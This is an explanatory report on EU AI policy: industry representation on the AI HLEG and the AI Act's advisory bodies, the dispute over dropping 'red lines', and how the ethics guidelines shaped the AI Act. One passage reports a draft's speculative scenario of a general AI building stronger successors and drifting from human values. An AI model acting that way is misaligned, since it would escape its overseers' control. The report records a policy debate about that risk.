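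In early June 2026, within days of announcing the Advisory Forum, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Danish businessman, chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes his role as advising President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and writing a report. His remit covered all of industrial AI, with a particular focus on data centres, high-performance computing and chip supply.

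The Commission did not hold a public call for the post. It told journalists that the role was unpaid and would end on 31 March 2027, and that Snabe would suspend his membership of the advisory boards of Google Cloud and of C3.ai, an American AI company. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that there were also safeguards for his return to industry, but that a spokesperson gave no details when asked about his links with technology companies.

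Four campaign groups asked von der Leyen to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes the Commission's rules, under which a commissioner "must ensure that there is no conflict of interest" between an adviser's duties and outside activities. The groups noted that Siemens had recently lobbied to take AI in some regulated products out of the AI Act. They also wrote that Snabe, whose mandate included data centres, still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million and sat on the boards of Temasek, an investment fund that holds shares in Amazon and Nvidia, and Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres.

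Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament asked the Commission to publish the selection procedure, the adviser's declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission did not regard his position at Siemens as a conflict. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the adviser "is there for the other side", meaning innovation.

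The chairman of Siemens may be able to teach a commissioner a lot about why factories are slow to adopt AI, and because his affiliation is well known, people can discount his advice accordingly. But it is unclear why he had to give up two advisory board seats when he could remain chairman of Siemens. His status is also less clear than it would be under the rules on expert groups. If he had joined a group in a personal capacity, the Commission would have had to publish his interests. If Siemens had joined and sent him, he would have openly represented the company. As a special adviser, he has direct access to the president, with no trade unionist or consumer advocate present to contradict him.

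In August the Commission told the members of Parliament that it could not release documents from its conflict-of-interest assessment because of privacy concerns (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). It had given much the same reason for withholding the HLEG members' declarations. People have a legitimate interest in keeping their finances private, but in both cases the Commission asks the public to trust a check that nobody outside it can examine.

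The Ombudsman, now Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 10 September. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that she at first asked the Commission only to reply to the campaign groups' letter, which it had left unanswered. The groups treated the inquiry as a larger victory. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), a press release from Transparency International EU, called on the Commission to rescind the appointment immediately.

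In November, after a complaint by four civil society organisations, Anjinho turned to the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's case, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns whether the Commission followed its staff rules and its rules on special advisers when it chose Snabe.

Snabe kept working, and on 30 November 2026 he gave von der Leyen a "blueprint" instead of the report due in March 2027, because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), the blueprint's main recommendations are that Europe raise its share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, set up a European chip design company, and develop its own AI models for languages and industry. It gives Europe 12 to 18 months to act. The News International's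 *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that the blueprint is not binding.

More computing power means more data centres, which could bring business to Bloom Energy and to companies in Temasek's portfolio. The campaign groups had warned of this in June. But the Commission had told Snabe to concentrate on data centres and chips before he started writing, and an adviser who owned no shares might well have given the same advice. If the Commission now adopts his targets, it will be hard to tell whether he persuaded it or it chose him because he already agreed.

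## How many seats industry holds

By most counts, companies and business associations held slightly less than half of the HLEG's seats. One count puts them at exactly half, and another at two thirds. The counts differ partly because the group's membership changed, and partly because people disagree about who belongs to industry.

### Counting the HLEG

When the group's ethics guidelines came out, *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 including lobby associations. Breton also gave Parliament a figure of 23, but his covers the final 50 members and apparently includes the associations. He sorted everyone into industry, academia, civil society and public bodies, and the six civil society seats could hardly have covered the business associations as well as the consumer groups and trade unions.

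*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* counts 26 business representatives among 56 members. The group began with 52 members and ended with 50, so the article apparently counts everyone who ever served. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) give the highest figure for industry representatives, two thirds of the members, in a footnote to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, but they do not explain how they counted.

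The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 ends with a list of the group's 51 members and their affiliations. Fourteen worked for companies such as Airbus, Google and Zalando, and five for business associations such as DigitalEurope and the European Banking Federation. Four others are harder to classify. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, is listed with a packaging company, a media company and the programme AI Finland, two members are listed with investment firms, and one was an independent consultant. Industry held 19 seats by this count, or 23 if these four are included.

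| Source | Whom the count includes | Industry seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG member list | Company employees and business associations | 19 of 51 | 37% |
| Klöver and Fanta | Companies only | 23 of 52 | 44% |
| AI HLEG member list | Company employees, business associations, the chair, two investors and a consultant | 23 of 51 | 45% |
| Breton | Final members, apparently with business associations | 23 of 50 | 46% |
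| *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* | Business representatives among everyone who apparently ever served | 26 of 56 | 46% |
| Klöver and Fanta | Companies and lobby associations | 26 of 52 | 50% |
| Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius | Not explained | Not given | 67% |

Klöver and Fanta found more company representatives than the December 2018 list contains, perhaps because they used the original appointments. In June 2018, VentureBeat named BMW, Santander and Sigfox among the companies in the group, but none of them was on the December list. Civil society also lost a member when AlgorithmWatch left in October.

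The two-thirds figure is much harder to explain. Two thirds of the 51 people on the December list would be 34. Counting the chair, both investors and the consultant as industry brings the total only to 23, so reaching 34 would take another 11 of the remaining 28 members, most of whom were academics. Without an explanation of how the scholars counted, the figure is too weak to support the claim that industry had a majority.

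Whether Jaan Tallinn, one of the two investors, counts as industry depends on the purpose of the count. VentureBeat described him as a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. *EU ethics guidelines published*, a page by CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to humanity's survival, calls him "our co-founder". He would count as industry in a tally of financial interests, but perhaps not in one meant to predict how members would argue, because someone who helped found such a centre could well want stricter rules than Google does.

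Counting consultants as industry changes the HLEG's total by only two percentage points, because the group had one independent consultant. It matters more for JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI Act's technical standards, where companies and consultancies together make up 55 percent of the members according to Euronews (2025), but companies alone make up 38 percent.

### Academics with industry money

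The count of 26 business representatives leaves out at least nine academics and civil society representatives whose institutions had funding ties to large technology companies. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, these ties were often worth millions of euros, and the institutions included the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft and the French research institute Inria. Adding nine to the 26 gives 35 of 56, or about 63 percent. That is close to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's figure of two thirds, but nothing in their footnote suggests that they calculated it this way.

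The nine had very different relationships with the companies. Luciano Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory received company money, also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles he published while in the group. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on responsible AI, which Google cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held his Google-funded chair throughout his time in the HLEG. He was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that charged corporate members such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft €15,000 a year. He chaired its task force on AI, in which all three companies took part.

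A professor at a large technical university may have no connection to the companies that fund it. A company can pay for a robotics laboratory without any of the money reaching an ethicist in another building. Sabine Köszegi worked at the technical university in Vienna, one of the institutions with industry funding, yet she openly criticised Google's conduct when she described the group's meetings to the press. Counting her as industry because of her employer's funding would be misleading.

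Floridi denied that the money had swayed him, saying he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had no part in choosing him for the chair and never interfered in his work, and that he did not side with any private or public power. Access Now, the digital rights group, also accepts money from technology companies. Its analyst Daniel Leufer said it had criticised industry's dominance of the HLEG and pushed for regulation and red lines, but added that it was not "an anti-tech lobby".

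Denials like Floridi's and Renda's are weak evidence, because people who had been influenced would probably deny it too, and might sincerely believe what they said. Leufer's reply is stronger evidence, because Access Now took positions that companies disliked, and outsiders can check those positions.

Mohamed Abdalla worries that self-selection makes views friendly to large technology companies overrepresented in research and policymaking, which can happen without anyone lying. If half of all AI academics are friendly towards these companies and half are critical, but the critics apply for company-funded posts half as often, two thirds of the applicants will be friendly even though the money has changed nobody's mind. Self-selection is a more plausible explanation than companies buying the opinions of individual members.

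Self-selection explains less about people who never applied for a company-funded post but whose institution takes company money. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who refused Google funding, said that AI researchers find it nearly impossible to avoid industry money. If he is right, counting every such tie as an industry seat would classify most qualified academics as industry representatives. Unlike a Google employee, a professor in a Google-funded building usually does not speak for Google, so the nine are better reported as a separate figure alongside the 26.

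### One company, three seats

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the German software company SAP in effect had three representatives in the HLEG. Klöver and Fanta report that Markus Noga worked for SAP, DigitalEurope lobbied for the IT industry, and Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The December 2018 member list doesn't mention SAP in the chair's entry, so it shows only one SAP seat.

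DigitalEurope had 65 large companies as members, including Google, Apple and Amazon, and had to speak for SAP's competitors too, so SAP did not control three votes. The association also represented companies with no employee on the December list, such as Facebook and Microsoft. Google had an employee on the list and was also represented by DigitalEurope.

These links don't change the industry total, because all three people already count as industry under the wider rule. But the links weaken Breton's argument that the Commission needed many companies in order to hear from many sectors. Officials learn less from a second person with ties to SAP than they would from a hospital or a small manufacturer.

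### The AI Act's two advisory bodies

The Advisory Forum has five permanent members in addition to its 174 appointed ones, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA 2026). ECNL counted 36 registered non-profits among the appointed members, or 21 percent of the appointed seats.

Not all of the other 138 members come from industry. One member, Nicola Gatti, is a professor at Politecnico di Milano (*Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). The European Commission lists the members' names in its register of expert groups, but its page on the Forum gives no totals by sector. If academics held 34 percent of the Forum's seats, as they did in the final HLEG, they would have about 59 and industry about 79, or 45 percent, almost the same industry share as in the HLEG. The real number of academics could be much higher or lower.

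The 36 may also include organisations that promote businesses' commercial interests, because many business associations are legally non-profits. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) reported that members of its network of national AI associations had joined the Advisory Forum. Civil society's share could therefore be below 21 percent, though it would have to be much lower to match the 12 percent it had in the final HLEG.

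The Scientific Panel comes closest to having no industry seats. The European Commission's (2025) call for members bars anyone employed by or under contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the bar lasts for the whole term. Candidates must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members. According to the European Commission, most of the 60 experts work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

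The Commission's web page lists the experts by name and nationality, and a separate document contains their biographies and declarations of interest. Announcements by research institutions fit the Commission's description. The University of Cambridge announced the appointment of three current and two former members of its Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced three more. Universities have more reason than other employers to advertise such appointments, so these eight experts are not a representative sample.

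The bar on contracts might not have excluded someone in Renda's position, because Google funded his academic chair but the College of Europe employed him. Two HLEG members, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, now sit on the Scientific Panel, and a third, Catelijne Muller, joined the Advisory Forum, according to ALLAI (2026), the organisation she leads.

### How large a share is too large

Whether industry was overrepresented depends on the share it should have had. The simplest standard seems to be an equal share for each group, which depends on how many groups are counted. The table compares several versions of this standard with industry's 46 percent of seats on the final HLEG.

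| Groups with equal shares | Industry's expected share | Industry's actual share of 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, academia, civil society and public bodies | 25% | Nearly twice as high |
| Industry, academia and civil society | 33% | Higher |
| Commercial and non-commercial interests | 50% | Slightly lower |
| Industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, civil society and academia | 60% for the three business groups | Lower |

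The last two versions come from the AI Act's article on the Advisory Forum, which did not exist when the Commission appointed the HLEG. The article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*, requires a balanced selection from five kinds of stakeholder, three of them businesses. If each kind got an equal share of the Forum's 174 seats, civil society would have about 35, almost the same as the 36 non-profits that ECNL found. The article also requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. If that means half each, the non-commercial side needs 87 seats, and at least 51 of them would have to go to universities and others outside the 36 non-profits.

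On 16 November 2026, the Forum's members elected one co-chair to represent non-commercial views, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and one to represent commercial views, Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Two positions are easy to split equally between two groups, so this offers little guidance on how the other seats should be divided.

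Another option is to compare industry's share of seats with its share of applicants. If 60 percent of the nearly 500 applicants to the HLEG came from companies, for example, industry's 46 percent of the seats would look modest. None of the published counts breaks the applicants down by sector. Even with that breakdown, the comparison would favour whoever has the resources to take part. ETUC struggled to get in, so a lack of willing applicants was not the only reason for civil society's small share.

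The Commission preferred to judge the group by its expertise. The member list partly supports this defence, since the companies on it made aircraft, medicines, chips and software, sold insurance and clothes, and ran telephone networks. But Breton's "sufficient number" of companies sets no upper limit. He also named data protection as a subject the group had to understand, yet Pachl had pointed out in 2019 that it had no academic expert in that field. Klöver and Fanta counted only four experts in ethics. Access Now and others may have filled some of the gap, but the need for expertise does not easily explain why the group included five business associations and no data protection scholar.

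Civil society organisations tend to start with the people AI affects. ECNL wants the Forum to bring in the communities most exposed to AI's risks. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) warned that, without the Forum, discussions about banned and high-risk uses would leave out underrepresented perspectives. A count of Forum seats would not include the "Reality Checks", meetings where, EDRi complained, the Commission had discussed the AI omnibus with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

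Seats cannot be allocated precisely according to who is affected by AI. AI in hiring or policing affects almost everyone, and companies are affected too, because they pay for compliance. Allocating seats by population would leave companies with hardly any, and officials without people who know how the products work. Looking at who is affected is more useful for finding groups with no seat. On the December 2018 list, consumer organisations had two seats, and trade unions, digital rights campaigners and blind and partially sighted people had one each. No organisation of patients or migrants appears on it, although the group was advising on technology that hospitals and border guards would use.

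## What members say happened inside the EU's first AI expert group

The main evidence of who won the arguments in the HLEG comes from what members told journalists, the successive drafts of the ethics guidelines, and an article by the official who coordinated the group. Seat counts cannot settle the question. Most of the members who spoke publicly had lost something they cared about, and the industry representatives they blame have said very little.

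### The red lines

In the second half of 2018, Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann got the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Bergmann worked for the online clothing retailer Zalando, where he developed algorithms.

They held several workshops. According to Klöver and Fanta, the resulting list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in workshops held by the group, described a leaked early draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

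Metzinger says industry representatives then gave the group an ultimatum over the word "non-negotiable": "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that after several meetings the chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove every reference to non-negotiable uses. Ursula Pachl, of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the business association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared.

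The opponents of red lines won earlier than press reports on the final guidelines suggest. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment on 18 December 2018, less than six months after its first meeting. By then the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns. Some outsiders thought even this version was too gloomy. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, warned in its comments that a negative tone could put European students off careers in AI. The heading had already changed by then, so these comments can't explain the change.

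All four topics were still in the December draft, mostly with conditions attached instead of a ban:

- People should always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.
- Automatic identification raised "strong concerns" where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified it.
- Anyone scoring citizens within a limited area of life should use a transparent procedure and ideally let people opt out.
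- On autonomous weapons, the group backed the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position.

The opponents had removed the label, but some of the idea remained. A few pages earlier, the draft still contained the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

### From the December draft to the final text

The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and released the final version on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The fullest account of the drafting is Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote the article in her own name. The table's last column relies on her description, except for the entry on long-term risks, which comes from Klöver and Fanta.

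| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Contested uses of AI | "Critical concerns" in the first chapter | Critical concerns in the last section, next to examples of beneficial opportunities |
| Conflicts between principles | "no set way" to resolve them | If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form |
| Long-term risks | A subsection with three examples | A footnote |
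| Ethical principles | Five, including "do good" | Four, without "do good" |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten | Seven |

Metzinger complained to Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. That claim is too strong, since Smuha quotes a passage stating that certain fundamental rights "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. She adds that the section on trade-offs resulted from the public consultation, so the text became stricter on this point after December.

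An absolute principle is much easier for a company to accept than a list of forbidden uses. A firm that sells face recognition software can agree that human dignity is absolute and still decide that its product doesn't violate it, but the firm could not claim that the product complies with a ban on face recognition software.

### The passage on long-term risks

The group's other bitter dispute, which was not simply between companies and everyone else, was over a passage in the December draft on dangers the draft called speculative. The passage described them as perhaps very unlikely but very harmful, and gave three examples. Conscious AI could suffer, perhaps on a large scale, and might need rights of its own. AI that made moral judgements and acted on them could weaken human responsibility. A general AI that kept building more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values,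 even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

Metzinger wanted to keep this warning, though he conceded that such scenarios were very unlikely. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if the warning stayed in. The final version had only a footnote, which recorded that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

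Nothing in the published accounts connects Floridi's objection to his laboratory's industry funding, and a philosopher who thinks superintelligence is fanciful has an ordinary academic reason to keep it out of an ethics code. Smuha writes that members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. She says that the dividing lines on the most controversial points, such as general AI and the principle of "do good", often did not follow the stakeholder groups. She does not mention the red lines, so her account does not contradict Metzinger's on that dispute.

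### Why a threat to leave worked

In both disputes, by these accounts, the side that threatened to walk out got its way. In the second, two people were enough.

Formally, the group could have called their bluff by voting, and any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, nobody did, not even Metzinger. The first page of the guidelines said that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

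But a walkout would have hurt those who stayed. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Commission had included companies partly because it would be up to them to apply the guidelines. If the companies had disowned them, the guidelines would have been worth little. It would also have looked bad for two of the group's few ethicists to abandon an ethics code.

Smuha argues that the need for consensus stopped any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. It did stop a group from adding text that others opposed, but it also let a group keep text out, which is what industry wanted on red lines.

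Companies did lose some arguments. Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of his company's ethics guidelines into the group's text. Thiébault Weber, the trade union representative, recalled the answer as "sorry – but no". Sabine Köszegi, the Vienna professor, said there was nothing wrong with the guidelines themselves, but that Google's conduct "is what made people mad". In one of their first meetings, the experts also argued about whether to write their report in Google Docs, and they chose a different system. These victories were small, since refusing Google's wording did not commit Google to anything, but they show that other members were willing to say no when a large company asked to add something to the text.

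### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger's broader charge is "ethics washing". In slides from March 2019, published by the European Parliament, he defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He applied the term to the ethics institute that Facebook was funding in Munich and to the guidelines companies were writing for themselves, and said politicians sometimes did the same. In a newspaper article on the expert group's guidelines, he called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

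Part of the timetable fits this charge. In November 2018 the HLEG suspended its discussion of policy recommendations, including possible laws, because it feared the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta point out that the pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The deadline is a simpler explanation. The Commission had given 52 people nine months to finish the guidelines, and Smuha says members heavily criticised the schedule.

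The pause was also short. The recommendations came out in June 2019, and Smuha says they called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns" and raised the possibility of mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. If companies were using the group to keep regulation off the agenda, they still let through a document that proposed considering it.

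Pachl was less impressed, and later called the recommendations on regulation "a rather watered-down part of the overall report". She had shared responsibility for drafting the proposals with Bonefeld-Dahl, and had predicted a difficult negotiation. Her view is compatible with Smuha's, since a call to explore binding rules is much weaker than a call to adopt them.

Smuha considers much of the criticism misdirected, because the Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines. After the consultation, a small legal task force went through the draft to separate ethical advice from legal duties, and the final text repeated that it was not meant to replace or deter regulation. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the guidelines were voluntary. It does not answer Metzinger's complaint about motive, which is the hardest part of his charge to prove, because a company that sincerely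 prefers voluntary ethics will say much the same things in a meeting as one that is trying to delay regulation.

### Critics who praised the result

Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". But he also told Klöver and Fanta that they were "the best and most substantial document we have on the planet so far", and he thought China and the United States had nothing similar. Two years later, in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he still said the basic European idea of competing through ethically reliable technology was exactly right.

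Access Now also had mixed views. In *Laying down the law on AI*, its HLEG member Fanny Hidvegi and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote that the process had been "misguided from the start" and had given industry concerns outsized influence. They asked the Commission to draw the red lines itself. But they praised the decision to derive the ethical principles from fundamental rights, which they expected to make it easier to write binding law later. If they were right, companies may have kept the bans out of the guidelines while agreeing to principles that lawmakers could later use to justify them. The AI Act did later ban some forms of social scoring.

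### How far to trust the accounts

Documents support part of the red lines story. The leaked draft confirms that the section existed, and the December draft confirms that it disappeared and that members disagreed about it. Two members from different organisations, Metzinger and Pachl, say industry pushed for the change. Only Metzinger reports the ultimatum and the chair's instruction, in an article published more than two years after the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta's 2019 report describes pressure from industry but no threat to leave.

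Metzinger had a stake in the dispute, though that doesn't make his account false. He sat in the group for the association that represents European universities, and his slides proposed spending 12.5 percent of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all those universities. He also wanted to move the debate from industry to academia.

The other side has barely been heard. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta on the claim that she had the red lines removed, and she did not respond to a request for comment for the later article. That article quotes her only on the group's make-up. She called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" and said she strongly believed in this diversity. Weber said "it was not a democratic process at all". Both could be right, because the Commission can pick a varied group without giving anyone else a say in who joins.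 Access Now's claim that business representatives formed a majority is harder to defend, since nearly every count puts them at half or less.

Charlotte Stix coordinated the group after Smuha, but she states in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) that she uses no information from her work there. She lists the "obfuscation of 'red lines'" among the criticisms without taking a position on it. She thinks the group's diversity helped it give informed advice, but she proposes that the Commission hand-pick missing civil society organisations, such as the European Network Against Racism, instead of waiting for them to answer a public call.

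Such members would have given the red lines more defenders, but no member can know whether the red lines would have stayed in. The leaked draft is the best available evidence of what a group without the objectors would have written. Even in a group with fewer companies, though, those that remained could still have threatened to leave.

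## From the expert group's advice to the AI Act: requirements, bans and risk levels

The table traces five subjects from the HLEG's ethics guidelines to the final AI Act.

The entries for June 2019 rely on ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, Access Now and the legal blog Inside Privacy (2019).

| | HLEG guidelines, April 2019 | HLEG recommendations, June 2019 | White paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
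|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for AI systems | Seven, all voluntary | Consider a mandatory assessment where AI could greatly affect people's lives | Binding for high-risk AI | Binding for high-risk AI | Binding for high-risk AI |
| Scoring of citizens | "Critical concern" | Ban on a mass scale | No ban | Ban for public authorities | Ban for public authorities and companies |
| Face recognition in public places | "Critical concern" | No mass surveillance, tighter limits on biometrics | "Broad European debate" | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions |
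| AI that passes for a human | "Critical concern" | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
| Levels of risk | None | "Risk-based approach", no fixed number | Two | Four | Four, plus separate rules for general-purpose models |

### The seven requirements

The first row shows voluntary advice for all AI turning into binding law for some of it. The guidelines asked everyone who develops or uses AI to meet seven requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and five of the group's seven have a clear counterpart there:

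- Human agency and oversight became Article 14. People must be able to understand a system's output, override it and stop the system.
- Technical robustness and safety became Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Privacy and data governance became Article 10, on the quality of the data that developers use to train and test a system. Privacy itself stayed with the EU's data protection regulation.
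- Transparency became Articles 11 to 13, on technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for use.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness became a duty in Article 10 to look for biases in the data and correct them.

Some of these requirements became narrower in the Act. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation, Gornet (2025) points out that the Act reduces fairness to data quality and the removal of bias. The guidelines had also asked developers to consult the people a system affects. The audience for transparency changed too, because the instructions under Article 13 go to the company or authority that uses a system. An employer therefore learns how its recruitment software works, but a job applicant does not. Article 86, which was not in the Commission's proposal, lets applicants ask for an explanation of a decision.

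The sixth requirement, accountability, appears mostly outside these articles. Article 17, for example, makes providers run a quality management system that assigns responsibility to particular staff.

The seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, has no binding counterpart for high-risk systems. Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover environmental sustainability. But makers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models consume.

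The most likely reason for this omission is that Articles 9 to 15 are rules for products. In *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, the political scientist Palladino coded 61 AI ethics documents and separated values, such as societal well-being, which describe the society people want, from principles, such as transparency, which describe the AI system itself. A company can test recruitment software for bias before selling it, but it cannot test whether the software will make society better off. Industry's seats are a poor explanation, because the expert group had 23 industry representatives and still put well-being on its list. Well-being dropped out only after the text reached the Commission.

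Parliament later tried to give all seven requirements some legal force. Gornet reports that Parliament proposed an assessment of high-risk systems' effects on fundamental rights and copied the group's list, unchanged, into the assessment's criteria. The final Act kept the assessment, in Article 27, but dropped the list. The seven requirements now appear together only in recital 27, which describes them as non-binding.

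Similar wording does not prove that officials took the five surviving requirements from the group. Palladino found transparency in 88.5 percent of his documents, privacy in 75.4 percent, accountability in 65.6 percent and fairness in 63.9 percent. Officials would very probably have required transparency even without reading the guidelines. Human control appears in only 49.2 percent, so its inclusion in Article 14 is somewhat better evidence of the group's influence, although some of the documents may contain material copied from the guidelines.

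The white paper is better evidence than the wording. From June to December 2019, the HLEG let outside organisations test the checklist that came with its guidelines. More than 450 stakeholders took part, Palladino reports in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. Drawing on their feedback, the Commission wrote in the white paper that existing law already covered most of the seven requirements. It suggested new duties only for high-risk uses, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties went into the proposal and then into the Act.

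The requirements can be traced through documents from the group to the law, but companies without a seat also had a chance to influence them during the test. Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life, does not come from the group's seven requirements. Makers of medical devices already had to run such a system.

### The bans

The April guidelines still listed the four disputed uses of AI as "critical concerns", according to Scottish Legal News' *European report raises 'critical concerns' over AI*. Legal Futures reported that anyone who scored citizens now had to let them challenge their scores.

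Less than three months later, the same group went further and advised governments to ban mass-scale scoring of individuals, refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, and define red lines with those affected. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* explains that such scoring could combine a person's criminal record with their behaviour on social media to judge their moral or ethical integrity.

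The group's membership had barely changed, so the new advice must have another explanation, possibly that companies had less to lose. They would have had to apply the guidelines themselves, but the recommendations were for EU institutions and governments, and a ban on scoring citizens would hardly have hurt Bosch or Zalando. Access Now welcomed the proposed ban but still thought the recommendations mainly aimed to spread AI as fast as possible, at the expense of making it trustworthy.

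The Commission did not take up the proposed ban at first, and its white paper contained no bans. A draft leaked in January 2020 had suggested a five-year moratorium on face recognition in public places, but the published version called only for a "broad European debate". Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer in London, told MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. If he is right, officials may never have intended to propose the moratorium, and its removal is only weak evidence that they gave in to lobbying. The leak does show that officials were considering a stricter measure than the group had recommended.

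Bans returned in April 2021, when the Commission proposed four. Two covered manipulation, one social scoring, and one live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places. The final Act has eight. The four additions cover predicting purely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, reading emotions at work or in schools, and using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as religion. Parliament had asked for bans in all four areas in June 2023. The guidelines had already raised one of these subjects. According to Legal Futures, they expressed concern about "lie detection [or] personality assessment through micro expressions".

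The manipulation bans appear to originate in consumer law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that they closely resemble a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which already prohibits sellers from materially distorting consumers' behaviour. The guidelines' principle of respect for human autonomy is consistent with the bans, but it was not the source of their legal wording.

The two scholars doubted that these bans would apply to many systems. Under the 2021 proposal, a system was banned only if it was likely to cause physical or psychological harm and its maker intended to distort people's behaviour, which few companies would admit. The Commission's examples were an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for too long and a talking doll that dares a child to do dangerous things. The final Act also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending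 it, but it requires the harm to be significant.

### What became of Metzinger's list

In 2018, Metzinger's workshops produced a list with four main items. The Act fully bans one, restricts another, requires openness about a third and leaves out the fourth.

Citizen scoring is now illegal if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a part of life unrelated to the original data. One of the Commission's examples was a system that flags children as at risk because their parents divorced or missed a doctor's appointment. The proposed Act covered only scoring by or for public authorities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that exclusion by a private delivery, telecoms or transport company can hurt a person as much as losing a public service. The final Act also covers companies, so it is closer to the group's June 2019 advice, which did not exempt them.

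The AI Act bans only some uses of face recognition. Police may not use it live in public places except in listed situations, and companies may not build databases by scraping face images indiscriminately. The Act permits many other uses, including searches of recorded video, but classifies them as high-risk.

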